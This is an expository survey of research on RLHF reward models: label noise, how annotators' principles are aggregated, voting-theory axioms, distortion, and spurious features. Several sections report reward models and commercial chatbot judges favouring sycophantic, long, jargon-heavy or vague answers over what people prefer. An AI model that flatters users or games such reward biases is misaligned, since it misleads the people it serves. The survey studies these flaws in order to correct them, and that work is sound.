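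### SEAL: disagreement with a quarter of the labels

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *SEAL* to study where a reward model departs from its training labels. They used 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, and two reward models from OpenAssistant. Buyl and colleagues also tested the later model. The earlier model was trained on the same data as the later one, except for HH-RLHF.

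The later model agreed with 74% of the human labels, up from 57% for the earlier one. It still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, although it was trained on these labels. In 8% of pairs, the earlier model agreed with the label but the later one did not.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether each response had each of 19 features, such as being helpful, harmless or eloquent. They treated helpfulness and harmlessness as the intended values and used its answers about those two features to work out which response it preferred.

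| Earlier reward model and the label | Later reward model and the label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 48% | 86% |
| Disagree | Agree | 26% | 74% |
| Agree | Disagree | 8% | 47% |
| Disagree | Disagree | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 Turbo tended to reject the same labels as the reward models. But it reported no difference between the responses in 73% of pairs, so the agreement rates can cover only the other 27%. When Revel and colleagues read pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell the responses apart either. A label can't provide much information about principles in one example, where a user asks about shooting bullet holes in a Chinese flag. One reply says "Sure" and then tells the user to find another way to express themselves, and the other tells the user to stop asking about the United States government.

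To see what the reward models had learned, the researchers estimated how many points each feature added to a response's score when the other features stayed the same. The two models' scores had similar ranges, roughly 14 to 15 points wide.

| Feature, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo | Weight in the earlier model | Weight in the later model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
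| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive in tone | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

The earlier model gave higher scores to responses that violated someone's privacy, and the later one gave them lower scores. Harmlessness went from a penalty to the largest reward in the table. Both changes are in the direction expected from the labels, but the change for coherence isn't. GPT-4 Turbo rated 87% of the chosen responses and 80% of the rejected ones as coherent, yet the later model penalised coherence. Raw shares and regression weights aren't strictly comparable, because only the weights hold the other features constant. Still, coherence is a better candidate for distortion than the overall 26%. Revel and colleagues didn't estimate the same weights for the human choices, so we can't tell from their study whether the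 reward model changed the order of the principles.

To test whether wording alone could change the result, a small language model, Mistral 7B, was used to rewrite 1% of the pairs, with instructions to alter only vocabulary and grammar. The later reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had not changed, only shifts in tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by roughly 10 to 13% when the chosen response became less positive or the rejected one more positive. This finding depends on GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of tone, whose reliability is doubtful. When two smaller models rated a sample of the same responses, their ratings of tone and eloquence had little or no correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's, though the models agreed well about harmlessness.

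### Corrected noise or shared bias

The reward model in SEAL disagreed with 26% of the labels, and it may have been correcting bad ones. Researchers and crowdworkers at Anthropic agreed on about 63% of a sample of comparisons. If every pair has a better response and each person picks it with probability *q*, two people agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so agreement of 63% implies a *q* of about 75.5%. A reward model that always picked the better response would then disagree with about 24.5% of the labels, and with more if some pairs are harder than others. The 26% in SEAL is therefore not evidence of distortion by itself.

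Alternatively, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a bias. They have different developers and architectures, but both were first trained on large amounts of text. Revel and colleagues suspect that this training led both models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness similarly, but could not test this without the original training data.

The agreement rates fit both readings. If GPT-4 Turbo saw a difference equally often in each row of the first table, it agreed with the human labels about 70% of the time and with the later reward model about 77%. The reward model agreed with the labels 74% of the time. If all three make independent errors, these rates imply that the human labels are right in 80% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo in 84% and the reward model in 90%. About two thirds of the reward model's departures would then correct wrong labels. If the human labels are always right, the same rates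 imply that the two models were both wrong in 16% of pairs, about twice as often as expected by chance.

Agreement alone can't decide between these accounts, because they differ over whether the errors are independent. Newer machine judges raise the same difficulty. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of machine judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. The possible reasons it lists include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not distinguish between them.

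Noise probably accounts for a good part of the 26%. People agree too little on these pairs for every label to be right, and on HH-RLHF all three reward models in Buyl and colleagues' study went against a consensus of principles less often than the annotators did. But SEAL provides little evidence about conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. When one response was helpful but harmful and the other harmless but unhelpful, SEAL's rule counted GPT-4 Turbo as preferring the helpful one. The later reward model instead gave more weight to harmlessness (2.09 points) than to helpfulness (1.08). The agreement between the two models must come largely from pairs without that conflict.

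Several new annotators could judge the pairs on which the reward model and the labels disagree. If most agreed with the reward model, the original labels were probably mistakes. If most agreed with the labels, the reward model had probably learned something other than the preferences behind them.

### Whose ranking is the standard

New annotators can settle the matter only if the judgement of people like them is the standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators might have. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the public.

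Suppose annotators prefer the response that gives out a private address in 60% of conflicts between helpfulness and privacy, while the reward model always favours refusing. If the annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, then whether the reward model is wrong depends on what the designers wanted. It has improved on its labels if the designers wanted privacy to come first, however many annotators disagree, and it has made an error if they wanted helpfulness to come first.

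If the labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether giving out the address would endanger someone, the reward model could be right and the majority wrong. Pooling many fallible judgements can produce a better answer than most of the individuals gave, provided their errors are reasonably independent. If the labels are evidence about a community's views, the designers want to know the 60–40 split itself. A reward model that always favours the same answer, whether refusing or giving out the address, misrepresents the community.

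If the annotators have authority, their order of principles should prevail over the reward model's, even if the model's is better by some other measure. On Coyne's account, that authority requires the annotators to be a random or representative group, and probably requires the developers to agree to be bound by them. The HH-RLHF workers are hard to describe as random or representative, since Anthropic chose them for how well they wrote.

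Coyne classifies HH-RLHF as evidence because Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. InstructGPT is his main example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened labellers partly by how often the labellers agreed with them.

Even the designers' ranking may not be fixed. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that labellers put helpfulness first when they labelled InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A reward model that ranked harmlessness above helpfulness would have departed from its training labels but matched the order its designers used in those evaluations.

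Unclear roles may also cause some of the noise. Coyne argues that an instruction to check whether a response is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. Two careful people could then give opposite labels because they were answering different questions. Repeating the task a week later might not reveal the problem, since each could give the same label again and look reliable.

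Coyne's remedy is to collect separate labels for separate qualities and to choose the annotators' role for each. Someone must still decide which quality takes priority when two conflict, and Coyne says that designers have to choose among the same three roles for that decision. Anthropic never asked HH-RLHF's workers to decide between helpfulness and harmlessness, so their labels contain no direct judgment on that conflict for a reward model to depart from.

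## Rare conflicts and annotators who disagree

Even 100,000 careful labels may not be enough to determine how two principles rank against each other. Most response pairs provide little evidence of that ranking, because both principles favour the same response or only one applies.

Suppose people's choices follow a reward that adds a weight for helpfulness, *w_h*, to a weight for safety, *w_s*. If response A is both more helpful and safer than B, A's margin is the sum of the two weights. If A is more helpful but B is safer, A's margin is the difference:

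$$\text{agreement: } m = w_h + w_s \qquad\qquad \text{conflict: } m = w_h - w_s$$

If people choose the better response in 95% of the agreeing pairs, the weights for helpfulness and safety must add up to ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Weights of 2.5 for helpfulness and 0.44 for safety fit these choices perfectly, and swapping the two weights fits them equally well. If the data also includes conflicts, and people side with helpfulness in 70% of them, the helpfulness weight must exceed the safety weight by 0.85. Helpfulness then has a weight of 1.90 and safety 1.05.

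In theory, pairs that differ on only one principle could also settle the order. When two responses are equally safe, the rate at which people choose the more helpful one measures the weight of helpfulness alone. But this works only if the weights add up in the same way for every prompt. Someone who cares a lot about detail in a recipe may give it no weight in an answer about poisons.

### How scarce the informative pairs are

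The more closely two qualities go together, the fewer conflicts a dataset contains. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a formula for this. If the differences between responses on two qualities are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in conflict is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The researchers tested the consequences on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI-generated scores for each response. They computed the labels from these scores, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, so the labels contained no human inconsistency. They trained each reward model on 15,000 pairs, using only the texts and labels, and varied the correlation between the two qualities. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and separately on pairs where the two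 qualities favoured different responses.

| Correlation in training | Conflicts expected from the formula | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar pairs would see accuracy fall by 1.7 points from the top row to the bottom, but on conflicts it falls by 6.7 points, to a level not far above guessing. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get by using the dataset unmodified. These reward models were small networks that took the fixed output of a language model as input, and a model trained end to end might do better.

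Counts of each conflict type in real preference data are hard to find, but counts of values give some idea. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 preferences from HH-RLHF by hand into seven groups of values. About 68% fell under seeking information or gaining knowledge, and 3.1% fell under justice and rights, the group that includes privacy.

The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three whole datasets. Justice and rights accounted for 1.8% of the texts in HH-RLHF, 0.2% of those in a collection of instructions with GPT-4's answers, and 0.04% of those in OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, or about eight texts out of 19,578. The classifier was right in 84% of a sample that people checked, so shares this small are rough estimates.

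Obi and colleagues counted what conversations were about, but did not count conflicts between values or determine which value took priority. In HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected responses have almost identical shares of every value the study reports. A conversation about rights may contain no conflict, but a dataset in which privacy seldom comes up can't contain many conflicts between privacy and other values.

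The figures from Buyl and colleagues also suggest that many types of conflict have few examples. If 15 to 20% of the roughly 44,000 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF contain a conflict, as in the test set, there are 6,600 to 8,800 such pairs. Spread evenly over the 210 pairs of principles, that would be only about 30 to 40 each. The number is higher if we count every conflict, since one pair of responses can contain several, but the conflicts are spread very unevenly.

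### When imbalance causes uncertainty and when it causes bias

A conflict's rarity alone doesn't push a reward model towards the wrong priority. Suppose a dataset contains 900 conflicts between helpfulness and referring people to experts, and annotators side with helpfulness in 80% of them. It also contains 100 conflicts between helpfulness and privacy, and annotators side with helpfulness in only 10% of those.

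A model that can give each conflict type its own margin will fit both rates. The best margin for the helpful response is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in the common type and ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, in the rare one. The 900 common conflicts make the first margin more precise, with a standard error of 0.08 against 0.33, but have no effect on the second. In the rare type, the 95% confidence interval for the helpful response's win rate runs from about 5% to 18%, which is wide but clearly favours privacy. With ten privacy conflicts instead of 100, and one win for helpfulness among them, it would run from about 1% to 47%. The estimate of how strongly people favour privacy would then be imprecise, but nothing would shift it towards helpfulness.

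A model that can't tell the two types apart has to use one margin for all 1,000 conflicts. Helpfulness wins 720 of the common conflicts and 10 of the rare ones, so the model predicts 73% for both types. At 73%, the upward pull from the common conflicts, 900 × (0.80 − 0.73) = 63, equals the downward pull from the rare ones, 100 × (0.73 − 0.10) = 63. The prediction is slightly low for the common conflicts and badly wrong for the rare privacy conflicts, where people side with helpfulness 10% of the time. A larger sample with the same proportions would make the 73% estimate more precise.

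On these conflicts, a model that separates the types can agree with 81% of the labels, compared with 73% for the pooled model. The gap would be nearly invisible if accuracy were measured over a whole dataset.

Most reward models fall somewhere between these two cases. Their input includes the prompt, so they can in principle distinguish a question about chest pain from a request for someone's address. But training may end before a model has learned to treat the rare type separately, and until then its predictions for that type will be skewed towards those for the common type. More training won't help if the text lacks the information needed to tell the two types apart.

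### When the annotators' objective depends on the prompt

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. One example is whether an HH-RLHF annotator was asked to judge helpfulness or harm.

A further difficulty is that the prompts here reveal the annotators' task. If everyone who judges harm does so on provocative prompts, the data can't show how the same people would judge an ordinary request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this confounding, as in medical research when the patients who get a drug differ from those who don't. Their example is medical experts who ask a chatbot about niche topics and also like answers full of jargon. A model can't learn from their choices alone whether jargon suits the topic or the reader.

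To measure the effect, the researchers used a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels added by Siththaranjan and colleagues, so that every pair of responses was judged on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Each training set had 30,000 examples, and the researchers varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt. At 100%, as in the original data, ordinary requests had only helpfulness labels and provocative requests had only harmlessness labels. At 50%, the objective was unrelated to the type of prompt.

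Unlike ordinary reward models, all of these models received the objective as an input. The simplest design added the objective to the text. Another had a separate scoring head for each objective and an adversarial penalty that discouraged the shared part of the network from encoding clues about the objective. "Mismatched" test pairs combine an objective with the kind of prompt that matches the other objective.

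| Objective matches prompt type in training | Simple model, matched pairs | Simple model, mismatched pairs | Adversarial model, matched pairs | Adversarial model, mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

With perfect confounding, both designs did little better than guessing on mismatched pairs, even though they were told which objective to apply. Including 10% mismatched examples in the training set raised the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, more than half the gain from full randomisation. The simple model gained only one point from the same examples.

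The synthetic labels may not match what people would have chosen, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. The failure at 100% doesn't depend on them, though. A reward model trained on a dataset that never combines a harmlessness judgement with an ordinary request could extrapolate in many ways, and its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset can't show which way it extrapolates.

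### When annotators rank the responses differently

The annotator's identity is also hidden context. Suppose a user wants to contact a teacher. Reply A refuses to give any address, reply B gives the teacher's work address, and reply C gives a private one. Privacy matters most to 55% of the annotators, who rank the replies A, B, C. The other 45% want the user to get an answer and prefer the work address, so they rank the replies B, C, A.

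| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first reply | Prediction of the fitted Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other replies. But if the dataset contains each comparison equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

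The reason is in the loss. At its minimum, the number of wins the model predicts for each reply must equal the number it actually has:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

Here *p_ij* is the share of annotators who prefer reply *i* to reply *j*. The left side increases with *r_i*, so a reply with more total wins gets a higher score. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 72.5%. A averages 55% and C 22.5%. Ranking candidates by their average share of wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training produces this ranking whenever it pools over hidden context, provided that data are unlimited, every pair is equally common and the model can give each reply any score.

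Putting B first is defensible, because no annotator ranks it last, while 45% rank A last. But the reward model then ranks helpfulness above privacy, even though most annotators chose privacy when comparing the two. A would rank above B if C were removed, or if the dataset contained the comparison between A and B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the others. A developer can therefore change the order of two principles by sampling different pairs, without any annotator changing their choices.

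Annotators could also exploit this. If the privacy-minded majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, putting A first with 55%.

Unlike the example, real preference data such as HH-RLHF have only two candidate responses to each conversation, so no third reply can directly change the order. A similar effect could arise if a reward model treated refusals in many conversations as one kind of response and partial answers as another. How often this happens is an open question.

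Pooling people's choices also discards how much each choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who might qualify and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points on average, yet 80% of the choices favor leaving it out. The researchers proved that no method can always rank the options by average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

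Distributional preference learning is a proposed method for detecting disagreement hidden in preference data. The reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number, and disagreement in the data widens the range. In one version, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels from HH-RLHF, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53% when it was trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that the labels depended on something besides the text, even though the model was not given information about which task each label came from.

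A developer can also score each response by the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases. Scoring by the bottom 1% of the range reduced this to 13% in one version, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. But this method also sets a priority, because the objective or group that a response satisfies least pulls its score down.

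### What voting theory adds

Developers often treat disagreement between annotators as noise around one correct answer. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that people can differ for legitimate reasons, and that a reward model should therefore meet the standards people expect of a voting rule. The first standard they consider, Pareto optimality, requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if the majority's choices between pairs form a consistent ranking that the reward model can express, the model reproduces that ranking.

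The Borda count satisfies the first standard but not the second, as the teacher example illustrates. Ge and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry training, like training with a broad class of other loss functions, can fail both standards when the reward is linear (a weighted sum of fixed features of the response). The reward model can then score one response above another even though every annotator chose the other.

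Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) apply this result to principles in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* by treating each principle as a voter. A response could then score higher than another that is both more helpful and less toxic. An example adapted from theirs needs only one voter, who values a response at half its first feature plus all of its second. Response X has features (1, 0), Y has (0, 0) and Z has (−0.1, 0.1), so their values are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and the voter narrowly prefers Z to Y.

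If the total size of the reward model's two weights is limited, training puts nearly all of it on the first feature, because X's large advantage over both other responses depends on that feature. Z then scores about −0.1 and Y scores 0, so the model ranks Y above Z, reversing the voter's choice. When several voters disagree, the loss itself limits the weights, because large weights produce large margins, which the loss penalizes heavily whenever a voter chose the other response. Comparisons that are common, or in which the responses differ greatly, then get most of the influence.

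In theory, making the model more flexible doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy constructed failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width, and they conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind language models. These are worst cases built for the purpose, so they show that a reversal can happen, but not how often. The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained did sometimes go against a consensus of principles, but less often than the annotators did, so those reversals could have come from the labels.

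Whether a reward model should always follow the majority is also debatable. If 51% of the voters favour one direction and 49% another, strict majority rule gives the 51% everything, and a shift of two points reverses the outcome. Hollender and Kraiczy note that a compromise may be better in many applications. The case for respecting unanimous choices is much stronger.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both standards. It ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, as far as a linear reward can express that ranking. In the teacher example, it would favour A. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy instead penalise a linear reward for each unanimous or majority choice it gets wrong (*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, 2026). On a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator, their method produced 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry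 reward.

A related line of work asks how much people lose when a developer sees only their choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion as the best achievable average benefit to users divided by the average benefit they actually get, in the worst case. Each person values responses between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own, in which a parameter β determines how reliably choices follow values. With one comparison from each person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

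$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At β = 1, someone who finds one response perfect and another worthless picks the perfect one 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. At β = 5, they pick it 99% of the time, and the bound is 2.5, so users may get as little as 40% of the achievable benefit. The bound gets worse as choices become more reliable because people with slight and strong preferences then choose the same response almost every time, which makes it harder to tell how strongly they feel.

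Standard RLHF does worse than this bound. Its distortion is at least about twice the bound when β is high, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers require the chatbot to stay close to its original version. Gölz and colleagues found that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the bound. Instead of using a single score, it searches for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. These are also worst-case results, and they describe the chatbot's output rather than the reward model's ranking of principles.

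Knowing who made each choice recovers some of what pooling loses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that extends the guarantee to each of several overlapping groups of users. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the method's distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method needs to know each user's groups during both training and use, and a reward model whose only inputs are a prompt and a response can't take in that information.

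### Reweighting, new data and written priorities

Reweighting is the easiest remedy to apply, but it helps in fewer cases than one might expect. In the example with 900 common and 100 rare conflicts, a developer could count each privacy conflict nine times. A model that already separates the two types would gain nothing, because its estimate for privacy would still be based on 100 choices. A model that pools them would predict a 45% chance that annotators favour helpfulness in any conflict. It would therefore rank helpfulness lower every time, and its agreement with the original labels would fall from 73% to 27%. Reweighting is most likely to help a model that can separate the types but hasn't yet had enough training signal to do so.

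It may also help with the reversals of unanimous choices. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward respects all unanimous choices if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all have the same length. Developers can rescale the comparisons to equal length, but they may need to reweight them or collect new data to cover the directions evenly. The researchers leave open what counts as even coverage when some comparisons matter more in use than others.

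Collecting more conflicts addresses the shortage directly. Another 900 privacy conflicts would cut the standard error for that type from 0.33 to about 0.11. The results on confounded objectives suggest that the first few thousand unusual combinations help the most, at least for a model designed to use them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to annotators at random, asking them for their reasons, and generating pairs that differ in one chosen respect. To learn which principle takes priority, though, developers would also need pairs in which one response gives up some of one principle to gain more of another.

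Pairs in which principles conflict are often close calls, so each needs labels from several people. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of how annotators split but won't make them agree.

A developer can also decide how to rank the principles and write the ranking down. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to read a principle along with a prompt and several responses, reason about them, and then score and rank the responses by that principle. The same reward model could be instructed to favour brevity for a customer service chatbot and detail for a research assistant. The developer can change a priority by editing the instruction instead of collecting new labels.

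Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles and set aside 50 for a benchmark, RABench. Four language models judged how well responses followed each principle, and an algorithm combined their judgments into rankings. Two people then checked every ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both accepted. They report that existing reward models generalised poorly to these principles and that their own model adapted to new ones without retraining. Their model also achieved the best results of its time on an established reward model benchmark when given a well-defined principle.

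This is better evidence that reward models can follow a stated standard than that they can resolve conflicts between standards. The 200 principles concern content, structure, tone, logic and style, with examples such as favouring concise language without jargon. A principle can combine several criteria in order of priority, but ranking responses by clarity is easier than deciding when privacy should override a user's request. Language models also made the benchmark's initial judgements, which people only accepted or rejected.

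A written priority replaces the annotators' ranking with the developer's, so it is a remedy only if the developer has the right to choose or knows what people want. In the example with 1,000 conflicts, the rule "put helpfulness first" would agree with 73% of the choices, the same as the pooled model. Adding "except where privacy is at stake" would raise agreement to 81%, but a developer who wanted to follow the annotators would have to look at the 100 rare conflicts separately to know that the exception was needed.

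## Surface features that stand in for principles

A reward model can fit its labels without learning the reasons behind them. If annotators prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers tend to be long, a model that rewards only length will agree with many of the labels. Length is a spurious feature here, a property that correlates with human preference in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Tone, formatting and technical vocabulary can also be spurious features.

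A spurious feature can reverse the ranking of two principles even when the reward model has learned the right weight for both. Suppose people give helpfulness a weight of 1.0 and caution a weight of 1.5, and a reward model learns these weights exactly but adds 0.8 for a long response. When a user asks for a schoolteacher's private address, a long, helpful answer scores 1.8 and a short refusal scores 1.5. The model ranks the answer higher, although most people would pick the refusal.

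If the refusal is the longer response, it scores 2.3 against 1.0, and the model's choice matches that of most people. The measured ranking therefore depends on which principle usually has the longer response. Suppose the helpful response is longer in 70% of conflicts. The model then favours caution in only 30% of them, while the weights of 1.0 and 1.5 imply that people favour it in 62%. Buyl and colleagues' method would rank helpfulness above caution for the model and below it for people. A length bonus of less than 0.5 would not change any of the model's choices in this example.

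### Telling a spurious feature from a real preference

Some people like long answers, or find a numbered list easier to read than a paragraph. A reward model that favours lists for that reason has learned a real preference. To test whether people value a feature itself or something that tends to come with it, researchers can change the feature, keep everything else the same and see whether people change their choice.

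*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a feature as spurious in a given collection of responses if it adds no information about a response's true quality once you know the prompt and the response's other listed features. By this definition, length could be spurious in answers to yes-or-no questions but relevant in tutorials. The definition depends on true quality, which preference labels don't supply. Many different reward functions fit the same labels, so a spurious feature can look just like one that matters.

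Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate of two answers, which is also the longer one in 75% of pairs. A reward model that can't check facts will fit these labels best by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. More labels of the same kind would only make its estimate of that gap more precise.

A feature that correlates with the labels doesn't always affect the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In their training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Editing cues like this out of the sentences while preserving the meaning sometimes changed the predictions of one model but not those of another trained on the same data. Counting features in a dataset can therefore suggest which ones a reward model might use, but testing whether it uses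 them requires editing the responses.

### "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog"

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used edited responses to test how reward models score five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both would contain any side effects of machine rewriting.

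Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs. All four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of several preference datasets. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They chose the version with list structure in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often. The models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. The reward models therefore seem to have overvalued only length, jargon and vagueness. Sycophancy was mainly a problem in three commercial chatbots that the researchers tested as judges, which chose the sycophantic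 version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs.

On individual pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, ranging from 12.6% for structure to more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. Agreement on jargon was no better than chance, since two judges who independently chose the jargon version at the rates above would disagree on about 49% of pairs.

Some of the disagreement on other features is probably noise in the human verdicts. The paper's measure of agreement among raters counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. The comparison is rough, because raters could also call a tie, but it suggests that many of these majorities mean little on their own. The overall rates are more reliable. On length, a gap of 26 percentage points over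 about 90 pairs is too large to be chance.

The raters were not the people who labelled the training data. Paid online participants judged four of the features, and three of the paper's authors judged vagueness because those questions required expert knowledge. The gaps could therefore partly reflect differences between the raters and the original annotators. The rewriting was also imperfect. In the published example of vagueness, the vague answer has eight short headings, so some of its higher score may come from structure.

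### How much the training data explains

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response had list structure, the label favoured that response 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

This imbalance explains less than it may seem to. It is largest for structure, which people in the controlled test liked about as much as the models did. For jargon, the proportion is only slightly above half. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the feature's correlation with the labels was about the same in the training data as among the new raters, so the labels don't obviously explain why the models favoured long and vague answers. A model could still have learned to reward length as a substitute for some quality it couldn't detect, but counting features can't confirm that.

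In the controlled pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that reward models may amplify subtle patterns in their data. Some amplification is automatic, because a reward model always makes the same choice on the same pair. If a list adds 0.1 points to an answer's score and two answers differ only in that one has a list, the model picks the one with the list every time, while people with the same slight preference would pick it about 52% of the time. This effect can exaggerate a slight preference but can't reverse one, so it doesn't explain why the models scored longer answers higher when people preferred shorter ones.

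The percentages are limited evidence about principles because they don't measure how much the model rewards length. A model that chooses the longer version in 60% of pairs might add 0.1 points for length or 0.8. In the schoolteacher example, only the larger bonus would put helpfulness above caution.

### Repair with counterfactual training data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs that break the link between a feature and the label. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. If a model rewards jargon, it will score the altered response too highly, and training will correct the score. The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary examples. They then fine-tuned the reward models on this data. The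 table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often models choose the version with the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
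| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. On length, the models moved towards people's overall rate but hardly got better at predicting which long answers people would reject. For structure and sycophancy, agreement appears to have fallen, though this could be chance. A fall would be expected, because the models hadn't favoured these features more than people did, and the new pairs always train a model to favour a feature less, whether or not people like it. Before using such pairs, a developer has to find out whether the feature is spurious, and the labels alone may not show that.

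Results for newer reward models suggest that removing a preference for length can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using short and padded versions of the correct answers. The OpenAssistant model that Buyl and colleagues had also tested picked the correct answer over a wrong one much more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

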